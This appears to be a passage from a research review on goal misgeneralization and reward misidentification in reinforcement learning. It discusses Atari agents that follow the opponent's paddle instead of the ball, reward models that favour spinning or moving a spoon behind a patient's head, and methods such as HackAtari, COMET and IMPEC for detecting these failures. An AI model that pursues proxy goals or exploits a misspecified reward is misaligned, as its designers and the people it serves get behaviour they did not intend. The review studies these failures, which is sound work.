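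To check their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. SCoBots and deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, had given little warning of this for the deep agents. The maps had marked both paddles and the ball, suggesting that the agents were playing for sensible reasons.

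The paper calls this shortcut previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent use its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

The SCoBots had an accurate, separate variable for the ball and still based their actions on a correlate. The bottleneck didn't prevent the shortcut, but it helped because someone who understood Pong could read the tree and recognise the mistake.

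Even so, the drop to random play looks more like lost capability than a wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which could help to separate the two explanations. If an agent moved level with the motionless opponent and let the ball go past, it would be skilfully doing the wrong thing. (*JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified collection of Atari games, offers a similar opponent as a ready-made option.)

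### Two repairs for Pong

The first repair removed the opponent from the list of objects. SCoBots trained this way could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. They won by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to catch, so they didn't need its position.

Guidance took different forms in different games. These are average scores over three training runs:

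| | Random play | Human | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |

The ordinary Pong score barely changed when the shortcut was gone, so nobody could have detected the shortcut from that score alone.

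The second repair was an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball. It also made learning easier, because an untrained agent scored a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. The researchers observed that agents trained with this reward didn't rely on the opponent. It isn't obvious why, since an agent that copied the opponent's paddle would usually be close to the ball and earn most of the extra reward too. Removing the opponent is more dependable because it makes the shortcut impossible.

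### Kangaroo and Skiing had different problems

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward than climbing, so agents tended to stay there. The cause is a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots completed the level.

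The problem in Skiing was delayed reward. The agent loses points for every second it takes but gets credit for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so it has trouble learning which moves earned that credit. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, which brought the score much closer to the human score.

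The concepts made these extra rewards easy to write but didn't ensure that the rewards were right. The first Skiing reward produced a new unwanted behaviour, which the designers noticed only by looking at what the agent did.

### A readable policy that never learned the goal

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a case that it explicitly calls goal misgeneralization. Its method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of training a neural network and then converting it into a tree. Only the actor is readable, because the critic is still an ordinary neural network.

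They trained an agent in DistShift, a small grid world where it has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent saw a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, and each test in its tree checked whether a particular object was in a particular square of that patch.

The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained essentially two rules. One kept an empty space on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall, and the other stopped it from stepping into lava. Following the wall happened to lead to the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. The researchers then retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places. The new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the altered grids.

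Getting stuck is arguably another loss of capability. Still, reading the tree showed whether the agent was seeking the goal or following a rule, which is hard to tell from behaviour. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues' calculation for telling these apart quickly becomes intractable outside tiny environments, whereas anyone who reads the short tree can see that it contains no rule for finding the goal.

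This is only one case, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen an environment designed to produce this kind of failure. They corrected it with more varied training data, which also works for ordinary networks. The tree helped by showing, before any test on altered grids, that the agent needed such data.

### Trees are readable only when they are small

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that VIPER, the algorithm that Delfosse and colleagues used, often produces trees with about 1,000 nodes. He considers these better suited to automatic verification than to reading. Smaller trees can perform much worse than the networks they come from. SYMPOL's developers compared several policies, including trees made by a simpler relative of VIPER:

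| Policy | Average nodes over five tasks | LunarLander score | Pendulum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 241 | −191 |
| SYMPOL tree | 50.5 | −57 | −323 |
| Converted tree, up to 5 levels | 60.3 | −197 | −1,251 |
| Converted tree, up to 8 levels | 291.6 | −150 | −854 |

Training the tree directly produced smaller trees and better scores than conversion did. The SYMPOL tree matched the network in simpler tasks such as CartPole, but the network scored much higher in LunarLander.

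If the tree replaces the network after conversion, its rules are the agent's actual rules, but the agent may play worse. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree only approximates it and might omit a shortcut.

### When does removing a concept help?

Removing the opponent's position worked because a Pong agent needs some cue for when to move up or down, and the ball was the only good one left.

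The corridor is different because the agent can follow the shortcut without using any concept. Suppose its concepts are its own cell and its signed distance to the coin (the coin's cell minus its own). If the coin is always in cell 5, the simplest successful tree has no tests and just steps right. A reader would notice that the tree doesn't use the distance to the coin. But removing the agent's own cell wouldn't correct the policy, because stepping right requires no information. An extra reward for getting closer to the coin wouldn't help either, since every step right would earn it. The designer would still have to move the coin during training.

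The cheese maze may be an intermediate case. The mouse needs some information about its position to reach the upper right corner. Removing the mouse's position might make it use the direction of the cheese instead, unless it could work out its position from the walls.

### Somebody has to choose the concepts

A person who removes concepts can also remove useful ones. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 69.0 with guidance and 97.1 without it. Some games also need concepts that SCoBots don't have. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent must navigate a maze, which a list of objects and distances describes poorly.

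*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) tries to automate the choice of concepts. Its algorithm searches a large bank for a small subset that still distinguishes states with different action values. When the concepts were perfectly accurate and the algorithm selected a quarter of the bank, it beat three simpler selection rules by 5% to 159% in four of five environments. It did poorly in Pong, where the bank contained 228 concepts, including several about the opponent's paddle. When a network predicted the concepts from images, making them less accurate, the algorithm did well in Pong too.

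This algorithm measures the value of actions in the training task, so it isn't designed to exclude shortcuts. In the corridor, it could leave out the coin's position for the same reason a bisimulation encoder could. A person choosing concepts by hand would probably include the coin because they know what the task is for.

Other researchers reduce the need for predefined concepts. *CDE* (2025) uses outlines of objects in the image as its concepts and treats labels from a vision-language model as noisy. *Prism* (2026) tests concepts in agents that play the board game Go. When the agent made random legal moves in every state assigned to a concept called C16, its win rate against the program GNU Go fell from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 covered only 15.4% of states. The test shows that good moves matter in those states, but it doesn't identify what C16 represents, so a person couldn't judge whether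 C16 was a shortcut.

### Information can leak through a bottleneck

A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a Pong agent learns its concepts and its policy together, and one concept is the probability that the ball is above the paddle. Values of 0.9 and 0.7 both mean "probably above". But the network could learn to produce 0.9 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.7 when it is low, and the policy could respond to the difference. The agent would then use the opponent's position even though a person had removed it from the list of concepts.

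Researchers call this concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept contains more information about the correct answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, it contains too much information about another concept. In the paper's example, a model recommends cancer treatments based on features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describe, so the model may learn to encode that information in a concept such as tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

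They identify several causes of leakage, including an incomplete set of concepts, weak training on the concepts, and concepts that can hold too much information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce performance. Low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept model, and the one with almost no leakage has so little because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image.

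One way to prevent leakage is to train the concepts separately from the policy and round each one to yes or no. This can hurt the policy's performance if the concepts leave out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to use only its bottleneck can make its predictions substantially worse.

SCoBots mostly avoided leakage because their object positions came from the game's memory and fixed functions calculated the relations. An agent outside a video game would need a learned detector, and the shortcut could reappear in that detector. A detector trained on ordinary Pong could estimate the ball's position partly from the opponent's paddle and still be very accurate. The decision tree would then refer only to the ball, and a person reading it would find nothing wrong. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection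 by hiding 5% of objects and adding random errors to positions. Versions of their agents that kept the neural network coped in every game except Kangaroo. But random errors differ from the error of a detector that has learned to rely on the wrong object. To find that error, the designer would have to hide or move the opponent and check whether the ball's reported position changes.

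## Do object-centric agents keep the intended goal when a game is changed?

SCoBots learned to play Pong by following the wrong object, even though they had separate variables for the ball and both paddles. Their input was an object-centric representation, which describes a scene as separate objects with properties such as position and speed. To test how object-centric agents handle changes more generally, researchers altered dozens of Atari games and tested agents that had trained only on the originals.

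### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of these games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road full of cars, and ten memory cells hold the cars' colours. Setting all ten to 0 turns every car black.

Other changes need more work, such as "lazy enemy" Pong, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The program compares the ball's position from one step to the next, and while the ball is moving towards the agent, it keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory.

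The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. Some change colours, layouts or rules, and some remove dangers. Others change the reward, but those can't test for goal misgeneralization because they replace the intended goal.

The researchers trained agents on screen images with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared them with at least three people per game:

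| Change | PPO, original game | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Frostbite with still ice blocks | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Freeway with cars of one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
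| Pong with a lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The agents did worse on every change, while people did better on all but Boxing. In most of these games, agents trained on the changed version did well, so the changed versions were not too hard to learn.

### People improve where agents fail

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The researchers wanted changes that make a game easier, because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty.

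About 130 people each practised one of 15 games online for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 games, by a large amount in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because players were tired or had memorised safe routes through the old maze.

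For each agent, the study measures the change in score relative to random play:

change = [ (M′ − R′) − (M − R) ] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the changed game. A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has become no better than random play. The PPO agent's score in Pong fell from 18 to −15 when the enemy was lazy. If random play scores about −20 in both versions, this is a change of −87%.

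On the 15 games that people also played, the results were:

| Player | Result in the changed games |
|---|---|
| People | Better in 13, worse in 2 |
| IMPALA (pixels) | Lost more than half its score in 10 |
| Other pixel agents | Larger losses than IMPALA |
| SCoBots (objects) | Lost less than 30% in 9 |

Across a wider set of 17 games and 32 variations, SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, at 20%. Object-centric agents generally adapted better than a pixel agent trained with the same algorithm, but they still had large losses on most gameplay changes. Blüml and colleagues conclude that dividing a scene into objects helps but isn't enough.

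An object-centric representation may not be necessary either. IMPALA learns from pixels, and its average score in the changed games stayed above that of expert human players. In lazy-enemy Pong, its score fell only from 9 to 6. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's training method produces smoother policy updates, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Colours matter less, positions can matter more

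Two of the games show where an object-centric representation helps. One agent in the study saw a binary mask, an image that marks only where the objects are:

| | Pixel agent (PPO) | Binary-mask agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 99 | 96 |
| Boxing, red player | −1 | 96 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 57 | −65 |
| Breakout, original | 391 | 259 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 4 | 256 |

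Colour changes had almost no effect on the mask agent, since its input contains no colours. But switching the boxers' positions hurt it far more than it hurt the pixel agent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mask agent trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agent for 200 million.

### What a lower score can mean

Delfosse and colleagues equate shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues argue similarly that if people find a change easy, an agent's failure shows that it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. But the agent may have lost capability even if the game didn't become harder for everyone. A person can control a red boxer just as easily, while a network that has always located its boxer by another colour may be unable to find it. The pixel agent's score of −1 is about what random play gets, which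 suggests confusion rather than skilful pursuit of another goal.

An agent that scores far below random play, as the mask agent did with −65, seems more likely to be pursuing a goal. The agent that followed the anti-expert in Shah and colleagues' experiment also scored well below random play. But a boxer that stood helplessly within reach of its opponent would lose badly too, so someone would have to watch the agent play to know whether it was pursuing a goal.

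Freeway is harder to classify. The PPO agent scored 31 in the original game and 39 when the cars were stopped at the edge, so it could still cross the road. In another version with all the cars stopped, it scored only about 8. A second pixel agent, MDQN, scored 34, 40 and 0.4 in the same three versions. IMPALA scored 35 in the last one, so it was still possible to cross the road there.

The chickens that failed may have been waiting for the cars to move. If they were stuck, they had lost a capability. If they were skilfully avoiding cars instead of crossing, they were pursuing a proxy goal, since avoiding cars usually helps a chicken to cross. Either would produce a score near 0. Putting a stopped car next to a chicken and checking whether the chicken backs away would help to tell which happened.

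In Kangaroo, all six pixel agents fell from thousands of points to fewer than 100 when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. The problem is again the reward, which favours punching monkeys. In the 2024 results, agents trained in the safe version from the start also scored 0 because they never found the remaining rewards, so a score of 0 there doesn't show which goal an agent has.

Shah and colleagues define capability by how little tuning a model needs, so researchers could also test for it by briefly training an agent further in the changed game and comparing it with a new agent trained there. If the old agent recovered much faster than the new one learned, it probably still had the necessary skills. The 2024 study did half of this comparison by training new agents on the changed games.

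### Why objects can still be correlated

Separating a scene into objects breaks the link between an object and its colour or background, because the representation can leave those out. But it doesn't change the relations between objects. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height whether the agent gets the two heights as pixels or as labelled numbers.

The corridor has the same problem. Suppose the agent's input is a list containing its own cell, the coin's cell and the end wall's cell, which in training might be (3, 5, 5). The second and third numbers are equal in every episode, so a reward model can use either one. The list makes the right rule, "reward when the first number equals the second", easier to express, but the wrong rule, which uses the third number instead, is just as easy to express.

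*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* makes this argument about Pong and proposes a causal world model as the remedy. Moving the ball changes whether the agent scores, but moving the opponent's paddle doesn't change where the ball is as it approaches the agent. An agent that planned with a model of how the ball itself moves could therefore keep returning the ball when the opponent behaved differently.

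### COMET extracts a game's rules

The paper's method, COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), tries to recover such a model from a running game:

1. Record play, including the screen and the contents of the game's memory at each step.
2. Detect the objects on the screen and their properties.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search for simple formulas that fit the data, to match each property to a memory cell. For example, the ball's height might equal a cell s_i minus 14.
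4. Search for a formula that describes how each of these cells changes, such as s_i := s_i + s_j. If the formula contains a new cell, find out how that one changes too.
5. When no new cells turn up, ask a language model to label them. Here, GPT-4o correctly identified s_j as the ball's vertical speed.

The researchers tested COMET on Pong and Freeway, using about 8,000 steps of human play per game. They compared its memory cells with published descriptions and changed some cells by hand to check for the expected effect. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to 0 should make it move straight up or down. Most of the extracted model was right, including rules for cars that move only every third or fourth frame.

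In Pong, COMET, a method for finding causes, identified a correlate instead. Its formula set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, but the opponent actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The error arose because the two speeds match in the vast majority of steps and symbolic regression favors simpler formulas. In Freeway, COMET included a memory cell that stays at −1 during play among the causes of the cars' movement, but changing that cell had no effect on their speed.

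The researchers propose correcting such errors by having COMET run interventions itself. In Pong, it could change the ball's speed and check whether this directly affects the opponent's speed. In the paper, they ran interventions only by hand, to check the finished model.

The mistake might do little harm to an agent that planned with this model. When the ball is coming towards the agent, the rule for the ball's movement is still correct, even if the prediction for a lazy enemy is wrong. Independent mechanisms are supposed to provide this kind of protection. However, an agent that used the model to aim shots past the enemy could misjudge where the enemy would be.

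Nobody tested either prediction, because the paper reports no agent that trained or planned with an extracted model. Its results concern the model's accuracy. They support the claim that a program can represent most of a game's causal structure, but they don't show what an agent with that representation would pursue. COMET also needs access to the game's memory, which an agent in the real world wouldn't have.

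### Describing positions relative to the player

The form in which an agent receives object positions can also affect what it learns. Most object-centric agents get absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. If a reward is five pixels to the right of the player, the coordinates of both depend on where they are on the screen, so the agent has to learn the same response many times.

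*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one object as an "anchor" (in Atari games, usually the player) and subtracts its position and velocity from those of every object. Moving the whole scene sideways then leaves the agent's input unchanged.

The agents trained on 13 Atari games with five seeds each. Some used a transformer, which can handle a varying number of objects, and others used a simpler network with a fixed number of inputs. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, relative coordinates raised the transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10 and the simpler network's from 0.62 to 0.77. A pixel agent scored 0.69.

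They then tested the agents on one HackAtari variation for each of ten games. With relative coordinates, the transformer lost 4% of its score and the simpler network lost 7%. With absolute coordinates, they lost 30% and 62%. The pixel agent lost only 7%, which seems to contradict Blüml and colleagues' results. But most of the variations were different, and the average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it can hide a collapse in a couple of games. The scores for individual games are more informative:

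| Agent | Pong, opponent hidden | Freeway, cars stopped | Ms. Pac-Man, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, transformer | 13 → 14 | 32 → 32 | 2,449 → 214 |
| Relative, simpler network | 18 → 18 | 32 → 32 | 3,643 → 241 |
| Absolute, transformer | 18 → −20 | 31 → 8 | 217 → 413 |
| Absolute, simpler network | 18 → −19 | 31 → 0 | 2,399 → 128 |
| Pixels | 17 → 17 | 32 → 32 | 3,907 → 466 |

The agents with relative coordinates apparently didn't need to see the opponent in Pong. The reason isn't obvious, because the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle predicts the ball's relative height just as well as before. SCoBots could also use distances between objects but still learned the shortcut. Relative coordinates may make the right rule easier to learn, but they don't prevent agents from learning the shortcut.

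The pixel agent's score of 17 is also surprising, because the deep agents in the SCoBots study fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the score shows that learning from pixels doesn't always produce the Pong shortcut.

In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, every agent that had learned the original game lost most of its score. Finding a route through unfamiliar walls takes more than knowing how far away the ghosts are. The drop looks like a loss of capability, although the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

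Relative coordinates could help prevent an agent from learning a proxy goal of reaching a particular place, such as the corner of the cheese maze, because they leave out the agent's own position. They would not help if the input included a fixed object that the agent could use as a landmark, and Derstroff and colleagues note that their agents can use static objects this way.

The choice of anchor also builds in human knowledge about the task. In a game called Tag, an agent must catch one moving target among distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target, but 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark. The designers chose the anchors by hand and assumed that objects were detected perfectly. They measured scores rather than which object an agent pursued.

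### World models that call themselves causal

An agent can also learn a world model made of objects and use it to choose actions. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents such an agent, called STICA. It divides each image into several "slots", which should correspond to objects, and learns to predict the reward and the next state of each slot. It then trains its policy on episodes generated by the world model.

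The causal part is a score between 0 and 1 for each slot, intended to represent the probability that the object matters for the decision. The policy and value networks multiply their attention to each slot by weights based on these scores, so they largely ignore objects with low scores. The paper defines "causality" as dependency between parts of the network's input, not causality in the sense of causal inference.

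Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight 3D tasks from Safety Gym, in which an agent moves to a target or presses a button among obstacles. STICA had an average return of 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, a leading agent whose world model isn't divided into objects. It also learned faster in most tasks. In a second set of tasks, its largest advantage was in pushing an object to a fixed place, where it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 16% for DreamerV3. Each result is an average of three runs.

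Removing components one at a time showed that the object-centric world model added little on its own, while the causal attention made a substantial difference. Attention maps showed that the value network's attention was concentrated on the target that gave reward.

These experiments measured return, success and learning speed in the tasks the agents had trained on. They didn't separate the target from something that had always accompanied it during training, so they provide no evidence about goal misgeneralization. The attention maps don't show whether the agents learned the intended goal, just as importance maps didn't reveal the Pong shortcut.

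Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same attention mechanism in an agent that searches through possible futures before acting. Their method is also called COMET but is unrelated to the tool that reads a game's memory. They evaluate it by its average score and how quickly that score rises. They caution that the "causality scores" are learned measures of relevance, not identified causal effects.

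## How does preference learning misidentify the causes of reward?

The Atari agents trained on rewards that the games supplied, but many tasks have no such reward. For example, nobody has a formula for how gently a robot should feed a patient, though most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference learning fits a reward model to choices like these and trains an agent on the model's output. An error about what causes reward can therefore arise in the reward model, before the agent starts training.

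### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference learning uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers one recorded episode, B, to another, A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two episodes. If B gets 2 and A gets 0, the probability is about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 100 would give the same probability.

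Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward.

Suppose a person compares walks along the corridor to cell 5, where the coin is, with walks to cell 1, and always prefers the walks to cell 5. One reward model could give 10 for touching the coin and another could give 10 for reaching cell 5. Both assign the same probability to every choice, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which is right.

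### Causes, nuisance features and noise

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such errors systematically. Their causal graph has four influences on the data:

- **Causal features** determine the true reward. In a feeding task, one is the spoon's position relative to the mouth.
- **Nuisance features** don't affect the reward but may correlate with features that do, because they share a cause or because of how people collected the data. The angles of the robot's joints are an example.
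- **Unobserved causes** affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's input.
- **Noise** changes which episode a person picks without changing the reward of either.

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. The learned reward itself is wrong, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward has been learned perfectly. Both errors can occur in one system.

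The two problems also differ in where the distribution shift comes from. The CoinRun agent failed when researchers moved the coin. A misidentified reward can make an agent fail even when the environment stays the same, because training the policy to maximize that reward leads it into situations that the reward model's training data didn't cover.

### Accurate predictions, poor behaviour

The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 episodes of an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They then compared every pair of episodes, using each task's known true reward instead of people to label which was better, which gave 52,326 preferences.

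| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

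The last two rows show that the fault was in the learned reward and not in the reinforcement learning, because the policies trained on that reward earned more of it than the successful policies did.

More data raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 60.3% with the full set, but success in the other two tasks never exceeded 10%. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was an exception because the larger datasets produced a reward that roughly agreed with the true one. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

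High accuracy on new comparisons was misleading because those comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data. The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast, which was outside that mixture. Angular velocity was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the reward model had given it a small positive weight. A weight of 0.01, for example, adds 0.05 at a speed of 5, which would rarely change a comparison, but it adds 1 at a speed of 100.

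### Noise, network size and missing information

Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect judge. One chose at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

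They also measured the distance between the learned rewards and the true reward using EPIC, which is 0 for equivalent rewards. On the situations in Feeding's training data, the reward learned from the random judge was closer to the true reward than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

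A larger network showed the same pattern. It matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233, where lower is closer) but worse during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Performance improved steadily with network size only on the Feeding task with the largest dataset.

Hiding a cause of reward was more damaging. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in only 4.0% of episodes. With all the causes visible, it succeeded in 97.3%. This is much better than the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the Feeding results seem to depend heavily on the details of the setup. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of episodes without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. A causal representation wouldn't help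 here unless the reward model could infer the food's state from its other inputs.

### A wrong variable and a wrong mechanism

Preference learning failed on Reacher and Feeding for different reasons. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the tip's distance from the target and the effort the arm uses. Removing the nuisance features, such as joint angles and angular velocities, drastically improved performance, and the policy did worse as more of them were left in. This is good evidence for choosing causal variables, since a reward model can't reward the arm for spinning if velocity isn't one of its inputs.

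Removing nuisance features didn't help in Feeding, because the main error involved a causal feature. The reward model used the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was the right variable, but it learned to reward the signed difference instead of closeness. Most training episodes approached the mouth from the front, where the two agree. A simplified version, with one unit of reward per centimetre, looks like this:

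| Spoon's position | 20 cm in front | 10 cm in front | At the mouth | 10 cm behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for closeness | −20 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Reward for signed difference | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |

The robot therefore tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Selecting causal variables fixes the Reacher model's wrong list of causes, but the Feeding model would still combine its causes in the wrong way. Comparing several training environments might not expose the Feeding model's error either, because the signed difference would predict reward equally well in every environment where the robot approaches from the front.

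The reward may have kept rising behind the head because of how neural networks extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, under certain training conditions, a two-layer network with ReLU, a common activation function, quickly becomes linear outside its training data. A slope learned in front of the mouth would then continue on the other side. Tien and colleagues used a related activation function but trained their networks differently, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also cautions that the result doesn't automatically extend to smooth activation functions.

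If the input were the distance itself, "smaller is better" would be a linear rule and should also hold behind the head. A well-chosen representation could therefore correct the mechanism as well. But episodes from the front don't show that distance is the better input, so the designer would have to know this already or collect episodes from behind.

Results from the Itch Scratching task give some support for choosing the representation this way. A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact, and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no nuisance features. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. A high-level causal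 variable can make a reward easier to learn, but here a person defined the variable, and the definition contained most of what the model was supposed to learn.

### Choosing which episodes to compare

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons during training, which should expose a behaviour like spinning. They added ten episodes from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance worse.

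*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies a harder setting, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and can only choose which ones to ask about. Its benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six grid-world tasks with features deliberately made to correlate with reward.

In three of the tasks, the agent must reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a good predictor of success. One of these tasks adds obstacles that can halt the agent elsewhere, which can provide evidence that calm water isn't the goal. In the other three tasks, the correlate is usually present in training but not in the test. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be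 any colour in the test.

Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of episodes ranked from best to worst. It uses a network that represents uncertainty about its own weights, and picks the episode whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most:

I = H(θ | T, ξ) − H(θ | ψ, T, ξ)

H measures uncertainty about the weights θ, T is the current list, ξ is the new episode and ψ is its rank. The first term is the uncertainty before the learner knows the rank, and the second is the expected uncertainty afterwards.

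IMPEC then asks a person to compare the new episode with a few on the list until its place is clear. If the list is A, B, C from best to worst and the person ranks the new episode, D, below A but above B, the learner can infer that D is also better than C. Longer lists save more questions. If the list has 15 episodes, four answers can be enough to determine how a new one compares with all of them.

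These are the average true returns over five runs, with the same number of questions for both methods:

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Water, lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
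| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The statistical evidence is weak for most tasks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The methods differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the correlate. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 runs of ordinary preference learning (p = 0.082). Ordinary preference learning needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

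IMPEC doesn't use a causal graph, so these gains come from better use of the available episodes. It can't create informative episodes that the recordings lack.

### Imagining and editing scenes

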